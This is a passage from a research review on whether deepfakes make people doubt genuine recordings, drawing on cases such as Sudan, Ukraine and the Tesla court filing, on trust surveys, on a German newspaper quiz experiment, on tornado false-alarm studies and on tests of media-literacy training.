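Among the reasons Mohamed coded for rejecting Ardol's claim, the most common, at 35%, was that AI could not have produced the recording. One commenter pointed out that a satellite navigation voice was audible in the background and that two speakers talked over each other. Others told Ardol to stand by what he had said, or thought he was too unimportant for anyone to fake. Only 10% of the coded reasons in comments on the al-Burhan recording concerned AI, while 37% were about distrust of the presenter. Another 16% came from people who accepted the fake recording as real but disputed what it showed, for instance by arguing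 that the army had good military reasons to occupy the buildings mentioned.

The argument that AI could not have made such a recording was sound in 2023 but has weakened as voice cloning has improved. A politician in Ardol's position today would face that objection less often, though the commenters' low opinion of Ardol might have been enough for them to reject the denial.

Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that Hemedti was dead and that every later video of him was fake. Prominent politicians repeated the claim, although deepfake detection did not support it. The Sudanese fact-checking organisation Beam Reports surveyed people about the rumour. Of the 378 respondents who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing that he was dead, only 52.6% believed the video was real. The other 47.4% distrusted it or were unsure.

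That is the strongest evidence in these incidents that large numbers of people doubted genuine video. But the figure combines disbelief with uncertainty, and it does not show how many of the doubters blamed AI. Some people said the man in the videos was Hemedti's twin, and others said he was a robot. A third of the 557 people asked about their feelings said the news of his death made them happy. Mohamed argues that many people accepted the rumour because they wanted it to be true, either to see Hemedti punished or because his death might end the war. Hardly anyone had a similar reason to want Ardol's recording to be fake.

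Official sources in Sudan also spread AI-generated material. In March 2024, someone used AI to fake a recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. Others later shared it as authentic even though it had been identified as AI-generated, and national television broadcast it. The official accounts of the Sovereign Council, the country's ruling body, circulated an AI-generated video of the Jebel Marra mountains. Sudanese viewers therefore had reason to doubt official footage.

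Mohamed warns against reading too much into the replies. People who comment on a political post haven't been asked whether they trust the recording, and they may be more partisan than those who read it and say nothing. X's algorithm also affects who sees a post. The study was meant to include an undisputed genuine recording for comparison but reports no results for one, so it can't show how much distrust a recording attracts when nobody has mentioned AI.

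### Accusations during the invasion of Ukraine

Early in 2022 the Ukrainian government warned that Russia might release a deepfake of President Zelensky surrendering. In March hackers put such a video on a Ukrainian news website. It was poorly made, and Zelensky quickly exposed it as fake. Many people who later discussed the video on Twitter said they had expected it.

Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, looked for signs that attention to deepfakes was damaging trust in real footage. They collected tweets from January to July 2022 that contained "deepfake" together with "Zelensky", "Ukraine" or "Putin". After removing spam, duplicates and bare links to news stories, they analysed 1,231 tweets in English, German and French.

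Sixty tweets called real material fake, while only 11 correctly identified a deepfake. Another 85 came from people who trusted footage from the war less because they feared deepfakes, and some of them rejected all of it. Twenty-one tweets described the entire war as a deepfake.

One video of Vladimir Putin attracted many of the false accusations. A flaw in the video file made his hand appear to pass through a microphone, and Twitter users took this as proof that he was in hiding or seriously ill. A few tabloids reported the rumour, and other users then cited the tabloids as evidence for it. As with Bongo and Netanyahu, people were already speculating about a leader's health and took a visual oddity as support for their theory.

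The comparison between 60 and 11 shows that false accusations were common in conversations about deepfakes, but it can't show how often people doubted war footage in general. The sample excluded anyone who believed a genuine video and tweeted about it without using the word "deepfake". There were also very few deepfakes to identify, and 25 further tweets correctly explained why a video was not one.

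Twomey and colleagues conclude that efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes may undermine trust in legitimate videos. The tweets they studied are consistent with this, but they had no comparison group of users who had not heard the warnings. They also left out tweets in Ukrainian and Russian, partly for ethical reasons, so their results describe people watching the war from a distance. Believing a fake or dismissing a real video would have been far more harmful for a Ukrainian judging a video about a nearby town.

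Authorities, like Twitter users, sometimes mistook real footage for deepfakes. In June 2022 the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna spoke by video to someone they thought was the mayor of Kyiv, and the call became widely known as a deepfake. Two Russian comedians claimed responsibility, and Twomey and colleagues think the pair more likely reused or edited clips from an earlier interview than used a deepfake. The call was a hoax either way, but blaming AI made the technology seem more capable than it was.

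### Tesla and the recordings of Elon Musk

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a concrete barrier while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was on. His family sued Tesla and, before the trial, asked the company to confirm that recordings of its chief executive, Elon Musk, talking about Autopilot were authentic. The recordings included a test drive with a CBS journalist and an interview at a TED conference.

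Tesla replied that it could neither admit nor deny this. In a court filing of 20 April, Tesla (2023) argued that Musk was the subject of many deepfakes, including a fake TED conversation about cryptocurrency, and that an apparent recording does not by itself prove that its contents are real. Musk had told the company that he could not recall the details of what he had said. But in the same filing, Tesla acknowledged telling the family that it "does not expect the file has been altered or manipulated".

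The judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument "deeply troubling". She objected that famous people could say whatever they liked and then "hide behind the potential for their recorded statements being a deep fake" (Nayak and O'Kane, 2023, *Elon Musk's lawyers argue recordings of him touting Tesla Autopilot safety*). She ordered Musk to testify for up to three hours, but only about whether he was the person in the recordings. Tesla's lawyer told her that the company had not meant to suggest the videos were fake.

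According to Tesla, the family had supplied the recordings as bare audio and video files and refused to say where they came from. The judge ordered the family to disclose the sources, and on 12 May they gave Tesla the web addresses of all but one recording. Ten days later, in a motion asking the judge to cancel Musk's testimony, Tesla (2023) said it had compared the files with the originals online and could now admit they were authentic. Santa Clara County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2023) records that Tesla withdrew a related motion on 22 June. The company settled with the family in April 2024, the day before the trial was due to start, according to Fortune's *Tesla settles wrongful death lawsuit brought by family of Apple engineer* (2024).

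Musk's lawyers raised the possibility that real videos were deepfakes without asserting that they were, though commentators often say they did assert it. This was less risky than a false denial, like that of the mayor who denies taking a bribe, because saying only that a recording *could* be fake is not a lie that anyone can expose. The judge criticised Tesla sharply but refused the family's request for sanctions, finding that the company had made an effort to answer their questions.

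No jury heard the argument, so the case can't show whether it would have made anyone doubt the recordings. The argument did take up time, and the family's lawyer described the exchanges over Musk's statements as very consuming. A family with less money might have given up on using the recordings.

### When some of the images really are fake

After riots in France on 17 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron complained about AI-generated images of the unrest. *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées* (Boero, 2026) reports that he spoke in Doha four days later, where he denounced foreign manipulation of information and criticised Donald Trump directly. The title, taken from Macron's remarks, means "scenes that never happened". His complaint is an obvious possible case of the liar's dividend, since a president has a motive to dismiss pictures of riots in his own country.

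But many fakes fitted his description. One post with AI-generated pictures of an alleged assault on an elderly couple had more than three million views by 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). The Paris prosecutor's office said it had no information to support the allegation. Enikos' *Γαλλία* (2026), a Greek news report, describes other fakes, including a Pink Panther and Palestinian flags beneath the Eiffel Tower, that circulated among real photographs of the riots. *French protests spark wave of fake content and online disinformation* (Kliszcz, 2026) adds that some posts used footage from protests in earlier years.

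Macron's remarks would be a false denial only if he was referring to genuine pictures, and nothing in these reports suggests he was. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Krise in Frankreich* (2026) reports that he saw no direct foreign interference in the riots themselves, so he was not blaming outsiders for the violence either.

His remarks were still a general warning, so they may have made people doubt genuine pictures too. Identifying the pictures of the elderly couple would have given viewers useful information. News organisations can also add to the confusion. EconoTimes illustrated its article about the fakes with an AI-generated picture of a Paris square, though it labelled the picture.

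### Photographs of the camps

Holocaust memorials have warned that AI-made images of the camps cast doubt on authentic photographs. This is the closest link between the present worry and the 1940s, because such photographs helped finally convince the doubters in 1945. Unlike in most of the incidents above, the doubt could arise without anyone calling a particular photograph fake. People might see invented scenes of camp life, learn that they are invented, and then trust the archives less.

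The experiment by Weikmann and colleagues on revealing deepfakes makes this plausible. But none of the experiments described earlier measured belief in historical photographs. Unlike with a clip on social media, archivists often know who took a historical photograph, when and where, and can compare it with other photographs, documents and testimony. A direct test would show people AI-made images of the camps, reveal that they are fake, and then measure belief in authentic photographs with and without this archival information.

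Online comments alone would be poor evidence of the effect. Holocaust deniers were calling Holocaust photographs fake long before AI could generate images. If they now say "AI" where they used to say "staged", accusations involving AI will become more common even if no one has changed their mind.

### What the incidents leave out

The same problem affects most of the other cases. Some of the Sudanese who rejected videos of Hemedti preferred to believe that the man in them was a twin, so they might have rejected the videos even if deepfakes did not exist. To find out how much difference AI made, researchers would need to know what the same people would have believed without it, and they cannot learn that from any incident.

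The incidents also do not show how common false denials are. Measuring that would require counting all the damaging genuine recordings that have come out, including those whose subjects apologised or said nothing. Many disputes also stay private. Farid told Mother Jones in 2019 that about half a dozen politicians from developing countries had asked him to analyse videos that often purported to show them in compromising sexual situations. He could not name them because of confidentiality agreements. The human rights organisation WITNESS runs a rapid response force that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensic experts, but even a complete count of its cases would cover only recordings that somebody already considered suspicious and important.

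Famous cases are also unusual. A denial that nobody believes rarely stays in the news, which makes denials look more effective than they are. But a completely successful denial would not appear on any list of genuine recordings dismissed as AI, because people would still think the recording was fake, and this omission makes denials look less effective. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Researchers could avoid part of the problem by listing damaging recordings as they emerge, before the people in them respond. They could then follow every case for a year, including those in which nobody mentions AI.

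## Surveys and field data: trust and behaviour over time

Repeated surveys come closer than well-known incidents to showing whether the public as a whole has become more doubtful, because researchers ask a new sample of people the same question year after year.

### Trust in news since 2022

The *Digital News Report 2025* found no fall in trust in news after text-to-image generators reached the general public in 2022, which suggests that they did not quickly make people distrust the news. The report, by the Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, covers 48 countries and territories. Average trust in news was 40%, the same as in the two previous years. Since 2015, trust has fallen by 16 percentage points in Britain and 15 in Germany, but it has been largely stable in both countries since the pandemic.

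Trust in the news media has kept falling in the United States. Gallup asks Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The figures below come from three of its reports: *Media Confidence in U.S. Matches 2016 Record Low* (2023), *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* (2024) and *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* (2025).

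| Year | Americans with a great deal or fair amount of trust in the media |
|---|---|
| 1970s | 68–72% |
| 1997 | 53% |
| 2016 | 32% |
| 2020 | 40% |
| 2021 | 36% |
| 2022 | 34% |
| 2023 | 32% |
| 2024 | 31% |
| 2025 | 28% |

Most of this decline happened before anyone could generate a convincing picture by typing a sentence. Trust fell six points between 2020 and 2022 and another six over the next three years, so the decline did not speed up when image generators arrived. Politics also affects trust a great deal. Democrats' trust fell 12 points between 2022 and 2023, and AI is unlikely to explain such a large change among one party's supporters in a year.

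Even a sharp fall in trust after 2022 would not have shown that AI was responsible. Wars, elections and politicians' attacks on journalists happened in the same years, and AI-generated images reached every country, leaving none to serve as a comparison. A steady trend doesn't rule out an effect either, because AI may have lowered trust while something else raised it. These surveys also predate most of the video generators that fooled Shykula and colleagues' students.

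Nor do these surveys measure belief in particular recordings, which can change separately from trust in the media.

### Worry, and doubt about real pictures

Many people say they are worried when surveys ask directly about fakes. In the Reuters Institute's report, 58% of respondents were worried about what is real and fake in online news, up four points since 2022. The share was 73% in both Africa and the United States, and 54% in Europe. But the institute cautions that this worry often comes from stories people disagree with or consider biased, rather than invented ones. About a third of respondents saw journalists as a major source of false or misleading information.

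Americans also have little confidence that they can recognise AI-generated content. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 5,000 adults, 76% said it was extremely or very important to know whether AI or a person had made a picture, video or text, but only 12% felt confident that they could tell, according to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*. People who worry about fakes can still believe true reports, and worry may even lead them to check a report and then accept it.

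A YouGov survey comes closer to measuring doubt. GovTech's *How likely are Americans to assume online content is fake/AI-generated?* reports that Americans who are unsure about something online are six times more likely to assume it is fake than to assume it is real. More than 60% said they came across such content at least several times a week. However, these results cover only items people already found suspicious, and nobody checked how many of those were real. *A Report on AI Content Detection & Reality*, which also draws on a YouGov survey, warns that the answers don't measure how much AI content people see or how well they detect it. For example, young people may want to appear skilled with technology, while older people may find it easier to admit that they can't tell.

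For *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 British adults read an article about protests in California from The Conversation, a reputable news site whose contributors are academics. Some saw the article's original news agency photograph, and others saw a closely matched AI-generated picture. Afterwards, 47.2% of those who had seen the photograph without a credit said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who had seen the AI picture without a label. Readers were therefore effectively unable to tell the real photograph from the AI-generated one.

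As with the clip-sorting tests, that probably overstates everyday doubt. The question also allowed only "yes" or "no", so many people who had never thought about where the picture came from would have had to guess.

The researchers had asked readers beforehand whether they wanted the site's weekly newsletter. Of those shown the uncredited photograph, 36.5% signed up, compared with 37.0% to 39.3% in the other groups, so the kind of picture made no measurable difference. Readers who thought the picture was AI-generated were about ten percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was genuine. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief drives demand for the news. But they did not assign the belief at random, and readers who already disliked the article may have been more likely to think its picture was fake.

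### The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment

Campante and colleagues ran a much larger test with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper used emails and a pop-up on its website to invite readers to take a short quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were subscribers.

The researchers randomly gave readers one of two quizzes. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures and asked whether the left picture, the right one, both or neither was AI-generated. The comparison quiz used only genuine pictures, including the originals of the AI-altered ones, and asked which country each was taken in. Both groups spent about four minutes looking at news pictures and answering questions, but only the AI quiz group had to confront how hard it is to recognise a fake.

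Readers got 28% of the answers in the AI quiz right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and about one in 40 got all three right. In the comparison quiz, readers got 88% right. The AI quiz thus exposed readers to fakes and also taught them by experience what they would otherwise have read in a general warning.

Both groups then rated how problematic it is that people can easily create realistic disinformation. The AI quiz raised concern by 0.31 standard deviations, although the average was already 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. It also lowered trust in every news source the researchers asked about. They measured trust on a scale up to 3, and the last column below gives each fall as a percentage of the comparison group's average.

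| Source | Average trust in the comparison group | Change after the AI quiz | Change as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| Bild (tabloid newspaper) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6.0% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6.2% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −7.7% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12.4% |

Trust in all the sources fell by similarly small amounts, between about 0.04 and 0.07 standard deviations. That looks more like slight suspicion of everything than a careful adjustment to each source. In percentage terms, the sources that readers already distrusted lost the most, as we would expect if people judge a recording by who supplies it. But percentages of a rating scale can mislead here, because X had so little trust to begin with that even a small drop was a large percentage.

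Readers' behaviour afterwards went in the opposite direction. The researchers could match about 6,000 participants to records from the newspaper's website. In the first three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited the site's pages 2.5% more often than the comparison group. The average reader made 4.7 visits a day, so this came to about one extra visit for every three readers over the three days. Heavy readers accounted for the increase, and light readers did not change their habits.

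Five months later, about 40 in every 1,000 subscribers in the comparison group had cancelled, compared with about 29 in every 1,000 in the AI quiz group. Campante and colleagues estimate that keeping these subscribers would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper. A survey alone would have missed the difference in cancellations, because readers who took the quiz reported more worry and less trust, and the quiz did not change how much they said they would pay for news.

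The result fits the researchers' prediction that reliable sources gain value as misinformation spreads, but there are other possible explanations. By offering a quiz on spotting fakes, the newspaper also presented itself as an expert on the subject, and readers may have appreciated the service. The researchers showed that the extra visits were not to other surveys on the site and did not come through social media, and that readers did not seek out more articles about AI. These checks don't show whether readers visited more because they feared fakes elsewhere or because they enjoyed a difficult quiz. One of the researchers, Felix Hagemeister, works for the newspaper, which had a commercial interest in the outcome.

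These readers could also respond this way more easily than most people, because nearly all of them already paid for a newspaper they trusted almost completely. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 38% of people said a trusted news outlet would be one of the first places they checked a suspicious report, compared with 14% for social media. But Americans tended to name the outlet that matched their politics, CNN on the left and Fox News on the right. Fear of fakes might therefore drive people towards partisan outlets as easily as towards careful ones.

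*How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* found that coverage of misinformation made people trust news on social media less and print news more. Most of that coverage blamed social media, whereas the German quiz showed readers that they could not reliably tell by eye whether a picture was real, a difficulty that applies to pictures in print as well as on social media.

The same team has since run a larger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). It planned to divide about 150,000 subscribers into three groups. One received an article and quiz on recognising deepfake videos, one received a different article, and one received no email. The third group would help show how much of any change comes simply from hearing from the newspaper. The registration gives no results.

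### False alarms and the "cry wolf" effect

Nobody has followed the same people through years of debunks to see whether they gradually stop believing true reports. The closest measured parallel is research on weather warnings. Forecasters repeatedly issue the same kind of warning and record whether the danger arrived, and people who ignore a true warning may die.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows, but the share varies by region. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with higher and lower shares of false alarms, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. They estimated that where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, there were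 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries.

This evidence is strong in one respect, because it is based on casualties rather than opinions. But Simmons and Sutter could not tell whether the victims had heard a warning and ignored it. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways the researchers did not measure, such as how easily people can reach a solid shelter.

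Later studies surveyed residents, and the results are harder to explain as a simple loss of trust. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. Yet residents' estimates of how often alarms were false did not match the county records, and people disagreed about what counts as a false alarm. For example, they may disagree about whether a warning was false if the tornado touched down in the next town.

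Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who had lived through more errors tended to see the warning system as less accurate. Those who saw it as less accurate trusted the National Weather Service less and were less likely to say they would take shelter in an imagined emergency. Each link was only partial, since people's knowledge and background also shaped how accurate they thought the warnings were.

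The clearest contrary result comes from *Cry Wolf Effect?* by Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), who surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and the actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more inclined to protect themselves. Dow and Cutter (1998) found a similar result for hurricanes in *Crying Wolf*, a study of South Carolina residents who received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in 1996, both of which came ashore elsewhere. The first false alarm had little effect on their decisions about the second hurricane.

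LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran a laboratory experiment, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, which let them control the number of false alarms. Participants decided on each simulated night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not make them significantly more likely to follow the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing did. People may forgive a warning that turns out wrong if it stated the uncertainty.

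These studies suggest that repeated errors can weaken people's response to true warnings, but by no means always do. It is also unclear from the casualty data how false alarms could make residents careless if those residents don't know how often their local alarms are false. People may copy their neighbours, or local officials and broadcasters may give warnings less urgently, much as cautious editors moved reports of the Holocaust to the inside pages.

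A debunked recording differs from a false weather alarm in several ways that affect how much doubt it should cause. The same agency issues both the false and the true tornado warnings, so its errors are direct evidence about its reliability, while a stranger's deepfake is much weaker evidence about a newspaper photographer's. People who learn that someone faked a recording on purpose may also suspect that others are doing the same, whereas forecasters don't intend to deceive. Finally, a guilty politician gains by persuading people that a real recording is fake, and tornado warnings have no equivalent.

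Residents also find out within an hour or so whether a tornado has arrived, so they can keep adjusting their trust. A dispute over a recording may last for months and never reach an answer both sides accept.

Acting on a false warning also does less harm than acting on a false recording. A family that shelters in the basement loses half an hour, while one that ignores a real tornado may lose everything, so sheltering makes sense even if most warnings are false. Acting on a recording may end a career or send someone to prison, so people should be much surer before they do it. In the earlier model, a rise in fakes lowered a resident's belief in the mayor's guilt from 97 to 67 per cent. Almost anyone would shelter from a tornado that was 67 per cent likely, but a court should not convict a mayor on those odds. The same amount of doubt can therefore damage evidence more than a weather warning.

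### How long the effects last and whether people act on them

The extra visits to the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* faded within weeks. Readers who had taken the AI quiz made 0.085 more visits a day than the other group in the first five days, 0.063 more in the next five, 0.051 more in the five after that and 0.033 more between days 16 and 20. Only the first difference was statistically significant. Hoes and colleagues found a similar pattern in the United States, where the doubts they measured were gone within a week.

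The gap in subscription retention, by contrast, widened over time. It was 0.4 percentage points after two months, which could have been chance, then 0.7 after three, 0.8 after four and 1.2 after five. Readers who read slightly more in the first few weeks may have formed a habit that made them less likely to cancel, even if they had forgotten the quiz and no longer felt the worry it caused.

In February 2026, Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no effect of the quiz on worry or on trust in any source. Trust in the newspaper averaged 2.997 out of 3, which suggests that the respondents were its most loyal readers. The result fits the view that the effect of one lesson about fakes soon fades, but it can't show what happened to people who had stopped reading the newspaper.

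In the British experiment, readers who thought the picture was AI-generated were less likely to sign up for the newsletter. In Germany, however, the AI quiz led readers to trust their newspaper slightly less but read it slightly more. The results may differ because doubt about a picture lowers readers' opinion of the outlet that published it, while worry about fakes in general makes a trusted outlet more useful.

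Reading a newspaper or ordering a newsletter is very different from acting on evidence. A German subscriber who opens the newspaper more often after failing the quiz may be looking for confirmation, as a sceptic would. The visit records can't show whether that reader believes the footage, or would vote, give money or testify because of it.

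## Tests of remedies: teaching people to recognise what is true

A good remedy lowers belief in fakes without lowering belief in genuine items, so a test should measure both. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* tested a short list of tips on spotting false news with American adults. The tips made people more doubtful of accurate news about cancer as well as inaccurate news.

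### Teaching people what reliable news looks like

Many such lessons describe only what is suspicious. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, for example, became famous for its seven signs of propaganda. Lessons could also teach people to recognise trustworthy reporting.

*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) lists some early attempts to raise acceptance of reliable news. In several studies, readers found a story more credible when a box explained who had reported it, how and why. In another study, tips on checking information made people more willing to accept scientific claims from reliable outlets they did not know. Fact-checks combined with opinion pieces defending journalism raised trust in the media.

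A less encouraging result came from a digital literacy lesson that made people more willing to accept stories from prominent mainstream outlets, but less willing to accept those from less prominent mainstream outlets. People may have learned to trust familiar names rather than good reporting. If so, that would hurt small newspapers, and probably also bystanders who film important events on their phones.

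Hoes and colleagues tested two sets of literacy tips. One set taught people to identify balanced news outlets as well as biased ones, but it did not improve discernment. This may be partly because tips about bias still direct attention to what is wrong with the news.

### Training people to spot AI-generated images

Advice about AI-generated images can make people better at telling true items from false ones and still make them doubt true items. In *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu (2025) asked 1,012 Americans to rate 20 real headlines with genuine photographs and 20 false headlines with AI-generated pictures. Some participants first read three tips about AI-generated images, which told them to look for garbled text, a sharp subject against a blurry background, and strange details such as extra fingers. Others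 read general tips about false news, and a control group read no tips.

On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the false headlines was 4.35 without tips, 3.84 after the general tips and 3.62 after the tips about AI. Average belief in the real headlines was 4.90 without tips and about 4.4 after either set of tips. The tips about AI widened the gap in belief between real and false headlines from 0.55 to 0.78 points, but they also lowered belief in the real headlines by about half a point. The general tips lowered belief in both kinds almost equally.

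Geissler and colleagues compared five kinds of training, none of which took long:

- Written hints described common errors in AI-generated images, such as merged fingers, glossy skin and misplaced shadows.
- Illustrated hints added an example picture of each error.
- A timed game awarded points for finding the errors in those pictures.
- Practice with feedback had people sort five real and five fake images, and told them after each one whether they were right.
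- A short explanation described how image generators work.

Participants then judged five real images and ten fakes. The researchers analysed answers from 1,112 Americans, and later repeated the experiment with 561 more. Untrained participants correctly identified 61.3% of the fakes and 84.0% of the real images in the first experiment, and 68.5% and 83.3% in the repeat. The table shows how far each trained group differed from the untrained one, in percentage points.

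| Training | Fakes recognised, first experiment | Real images recognised, first experiment | Fakes recognised, repeat | Real images recognised, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written hints | +7.5 | −1.0 | +11.3 | −5.6 |
| Illustrated hints | +13.0 | −4.0 | +12.6 | −0.2 |
| Timed game | +4.4 | −2.6 | +9.2 | −8.5 |
| Practice with feedback | −1.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 | +1.7 |
| Explanation of generators | +3.2 | 0.0 | +3.3 | −3.1 |

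Both kinds of hints helped people recognise fakes in both experiments. But the results don't establish Geissler and colleagues' conclusion that their training generally did not make people more sceptical of real images. The researchers tested whether any loss in recognising real images was smaller than five points, and for the hints the results were inconclusive in both experiments. The illustrated hints could have reduced recognition of real images by as much as nine points in the first experiment and seven in the repeat. The loss among people who played the game in the repeat is unlikely to be due to chance.

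Two weeks later, the researchers tested people again on new images. Those who had seen the illustrated hints recognised 68.4% of the fakes, compared with 63.5% for the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance. In the repeat experiment, the figures were 77.5% and 68.9%, a statistically significant difference. The benefit of one brief lesson therefore shrinks but may not disappear.

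Hints about visible errors also go out of date. Geissler and colleagues made most of their example pictures with DALL-E 3, an image generator from 2023, and acknowledge that the examples were not fully realistic. Only half of the AI-generated pictures that Guo and colleagues used had any of the flaws their tips described. Someone who has learned to count fingers may accept a newer fake because its hands look right. The same habit can make people reject genuine footage, as when social media users thought they saw six fingers on Netanyahu's hand.

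### Practising on true and false items

Training that shows people only fakes may teach them to expect fakes. Geissler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which repeated training on the flaws in synthetic faces made people call more faces synthetic. The experimenters suspected that this happened because the training included no real faces. Practising on both real and synthetic faces, with feedback, might avoid the problem.

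Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues (2026), in *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment*, tested whether practice helps people tell true headlines from false ones. Participants first looked at headlines labelled true or false, then sorted others themselves and learned after each one whether they were right. Nobody told them what to look for. Across three experiments with 1,135 people, the practice improved discernment by 0.24 standard deviations, but it also shifted people towards answering "false" by 0.43 standard deviations.

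Most of that shift came from better rejection of false headlines. In the third experiment, ratings on a six-point scale fell by 0.44 points for false headlines and by only 0.15 for true ones, though the Loss for true headlines was still statistically significant. In a further study, participants did the same exercise without labels or feedback. They did not get better at telling true from false, and they rated both kinds of headline as less likely to be true. This suggests that people need the corrections to improve, and that sorting headlines alone may make them more suspicious.

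Feedback increased belief in real news among players of *Bad News*, a game designed to inoculate people against misinformation. Leder and colleagues had 191 people play the game and then rate twelve practice posts, nine misleading and three real. Half received feedback on their ratings. A week later, credibility ratings for misinformation had fallen by 0.56 standard deviations more in the feedback group than in the other group, and ratings for real news had risen by 1.03 standard deviations more. In a second experiment, with 312 people in Britain, simple feedback produced smaller changes in the same directions.

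These are the best results for true items among the remedies described here, but each test used only three real posts, and participants had already rated them once before playing. Unlike tips about fakes, the feedback also showed people when they had been too suspicious. In the online version of *Harmony Square*, a similar game, players who call a real headline misleading see a message that "sometimes a headline is just a headline".

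Geissler and colleagues trained people on ten images with feedback, but the practice did not help. Ten images may have been too few, but Geissler and colleagues also cite a study that gave people feedback on 128 faces, and their accuracy improved but was still about the level of guessing. People can look for clues in what a headline claims, but a good synthetic face may have none that they can learn to see.

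The best mix of true and false items for people to practise on is also unclear. *The news we use*, a review of the test materials in fake news research, describes an experiment in which people saw either 80% real headlines and 20% fake ones, or the reverse. They were worse at recognising whichever kind was rarer. People who practise on an even mix may therefore expect too many fakes when they go back to a mostly accurate news site. A realistic mix would avoid this but contain few fakes to learn from.

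One experiment suggests that remedies can still work when false items are less common. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* tested a nudge, a light prompt that leaves people free to choose, when 12.5%, 20% or 50% of headlines were false. The experiment tested sharing rather than belief. The nudge made people better at choosing true headlines over false ones to share, and there was no clear evidence that the improvement depended on the proportion of false headlines.

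### Alternatives to a general warning

Researchers have tested naming the fake item far more thoroughly than the other alternatives. Clayton and colleagues' tags, for example, reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. *Fact checks work* (Reynolds, 2024) reports that two MIT scientists found that such warnings reduce belief in false posts even among people who distrust fact-checkers.

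Mistaken warnings can also make people doubt true news. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports a study in Britain, Germany and Italy in which people saw posts with comments from other users questioning the posts' accuracy. In Britain, these comments lowered the perceived accuracy of true news by 0.05 to 0.17 points, depending on the kind of comment, though the smallest drop could be due to chance. The researchers found no good evidence that the comments affected true and false posts differently. Warnings about specific items therefore help only if the people giving them are usually right, which is not assured when anyone can comment.

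Telling people how common fakes are is still mostly a proposal, since the news report that Hoes and colleagues tested gave no figure. A number might help, as the probability of ice did in the road-treatment experiment, but it would have to describe the kind of material people are judging. The share of fakes on a newspaper's website, for example, would be little help in judging anonymous videos of a riot.

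People could be warned that someone caught on a genuine recording may call it a deepfake. Schiff and colleagues gave this warning in a Brookings article, but their experiments did not test its effect. The warning could also lead people to ignore honest denials of forged videos, so a proper test would include both honest and false denials and check whether people got better at telling them apart.

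Fact-checkers can also confirm that disputed items are genuine, as Tuquero did with Netanyahu's coffee shop video. The closest experimental evidence comes from Schiff and colleagues, who tested a fact-check of a politician's denial. The fact-check confirmed that the politician had made the reported remarks, and the result was encouraging but weak.

People who get used to confirmations might start to doubt recordings that nobody has confirmed. In Darapaneni and colleagues' model, recordings without a signature face a similar disadvantage. An experiment could measure this effect by confirming some genuine clips and asking people whether they believe other genuine clips that haven't been confirmed.

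### Whether to fight fakes or build trust

Researchers disagree about whether to focus on reducing belief in false items or increasing belief in true ones. Undark's podcast episode *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) brought together the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and the psychologist Sander van der Linden, who differ on how serious the problem is. Mercier wrote the 2022 paper with Acerbi and Altay. Van der Linden studies inoculation games and worked on the feedback experiments with Leder.

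Acerbi and colleagues argue that more effort should go into raising acceptance of reliable news. In their computer model, 5% of the news is misinformation, and people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation. The score is the number of true items people accept minus the number of false ones, per 100 items of news. People accept 57 true items and 1.5 false ones, so the score is 55.5.

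Ending all belief in misinformation would raise the score by only 1.5 points. Acerbi and colleagues report from their simulations that raising acceptance of reliable news from 60% to 61% would improve the score by as much. A direct calculation with the same numbers gives 61.6%, which is still a very small increase. Pfänder and Altay's finding that people lean towards doubt when they judge news also supports giving priority to raising acceptance of reliable news.

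However, gullible people also do well on this score. People who believed everything would accept 95 true items and 5 false ones, for a score of 90. A lesson that made people more trusting of everything would therefore look very successful, even though it taught them nothing about telling true from false. Getting people to accept more true items is a good aim only if they don't also believe more fakes.

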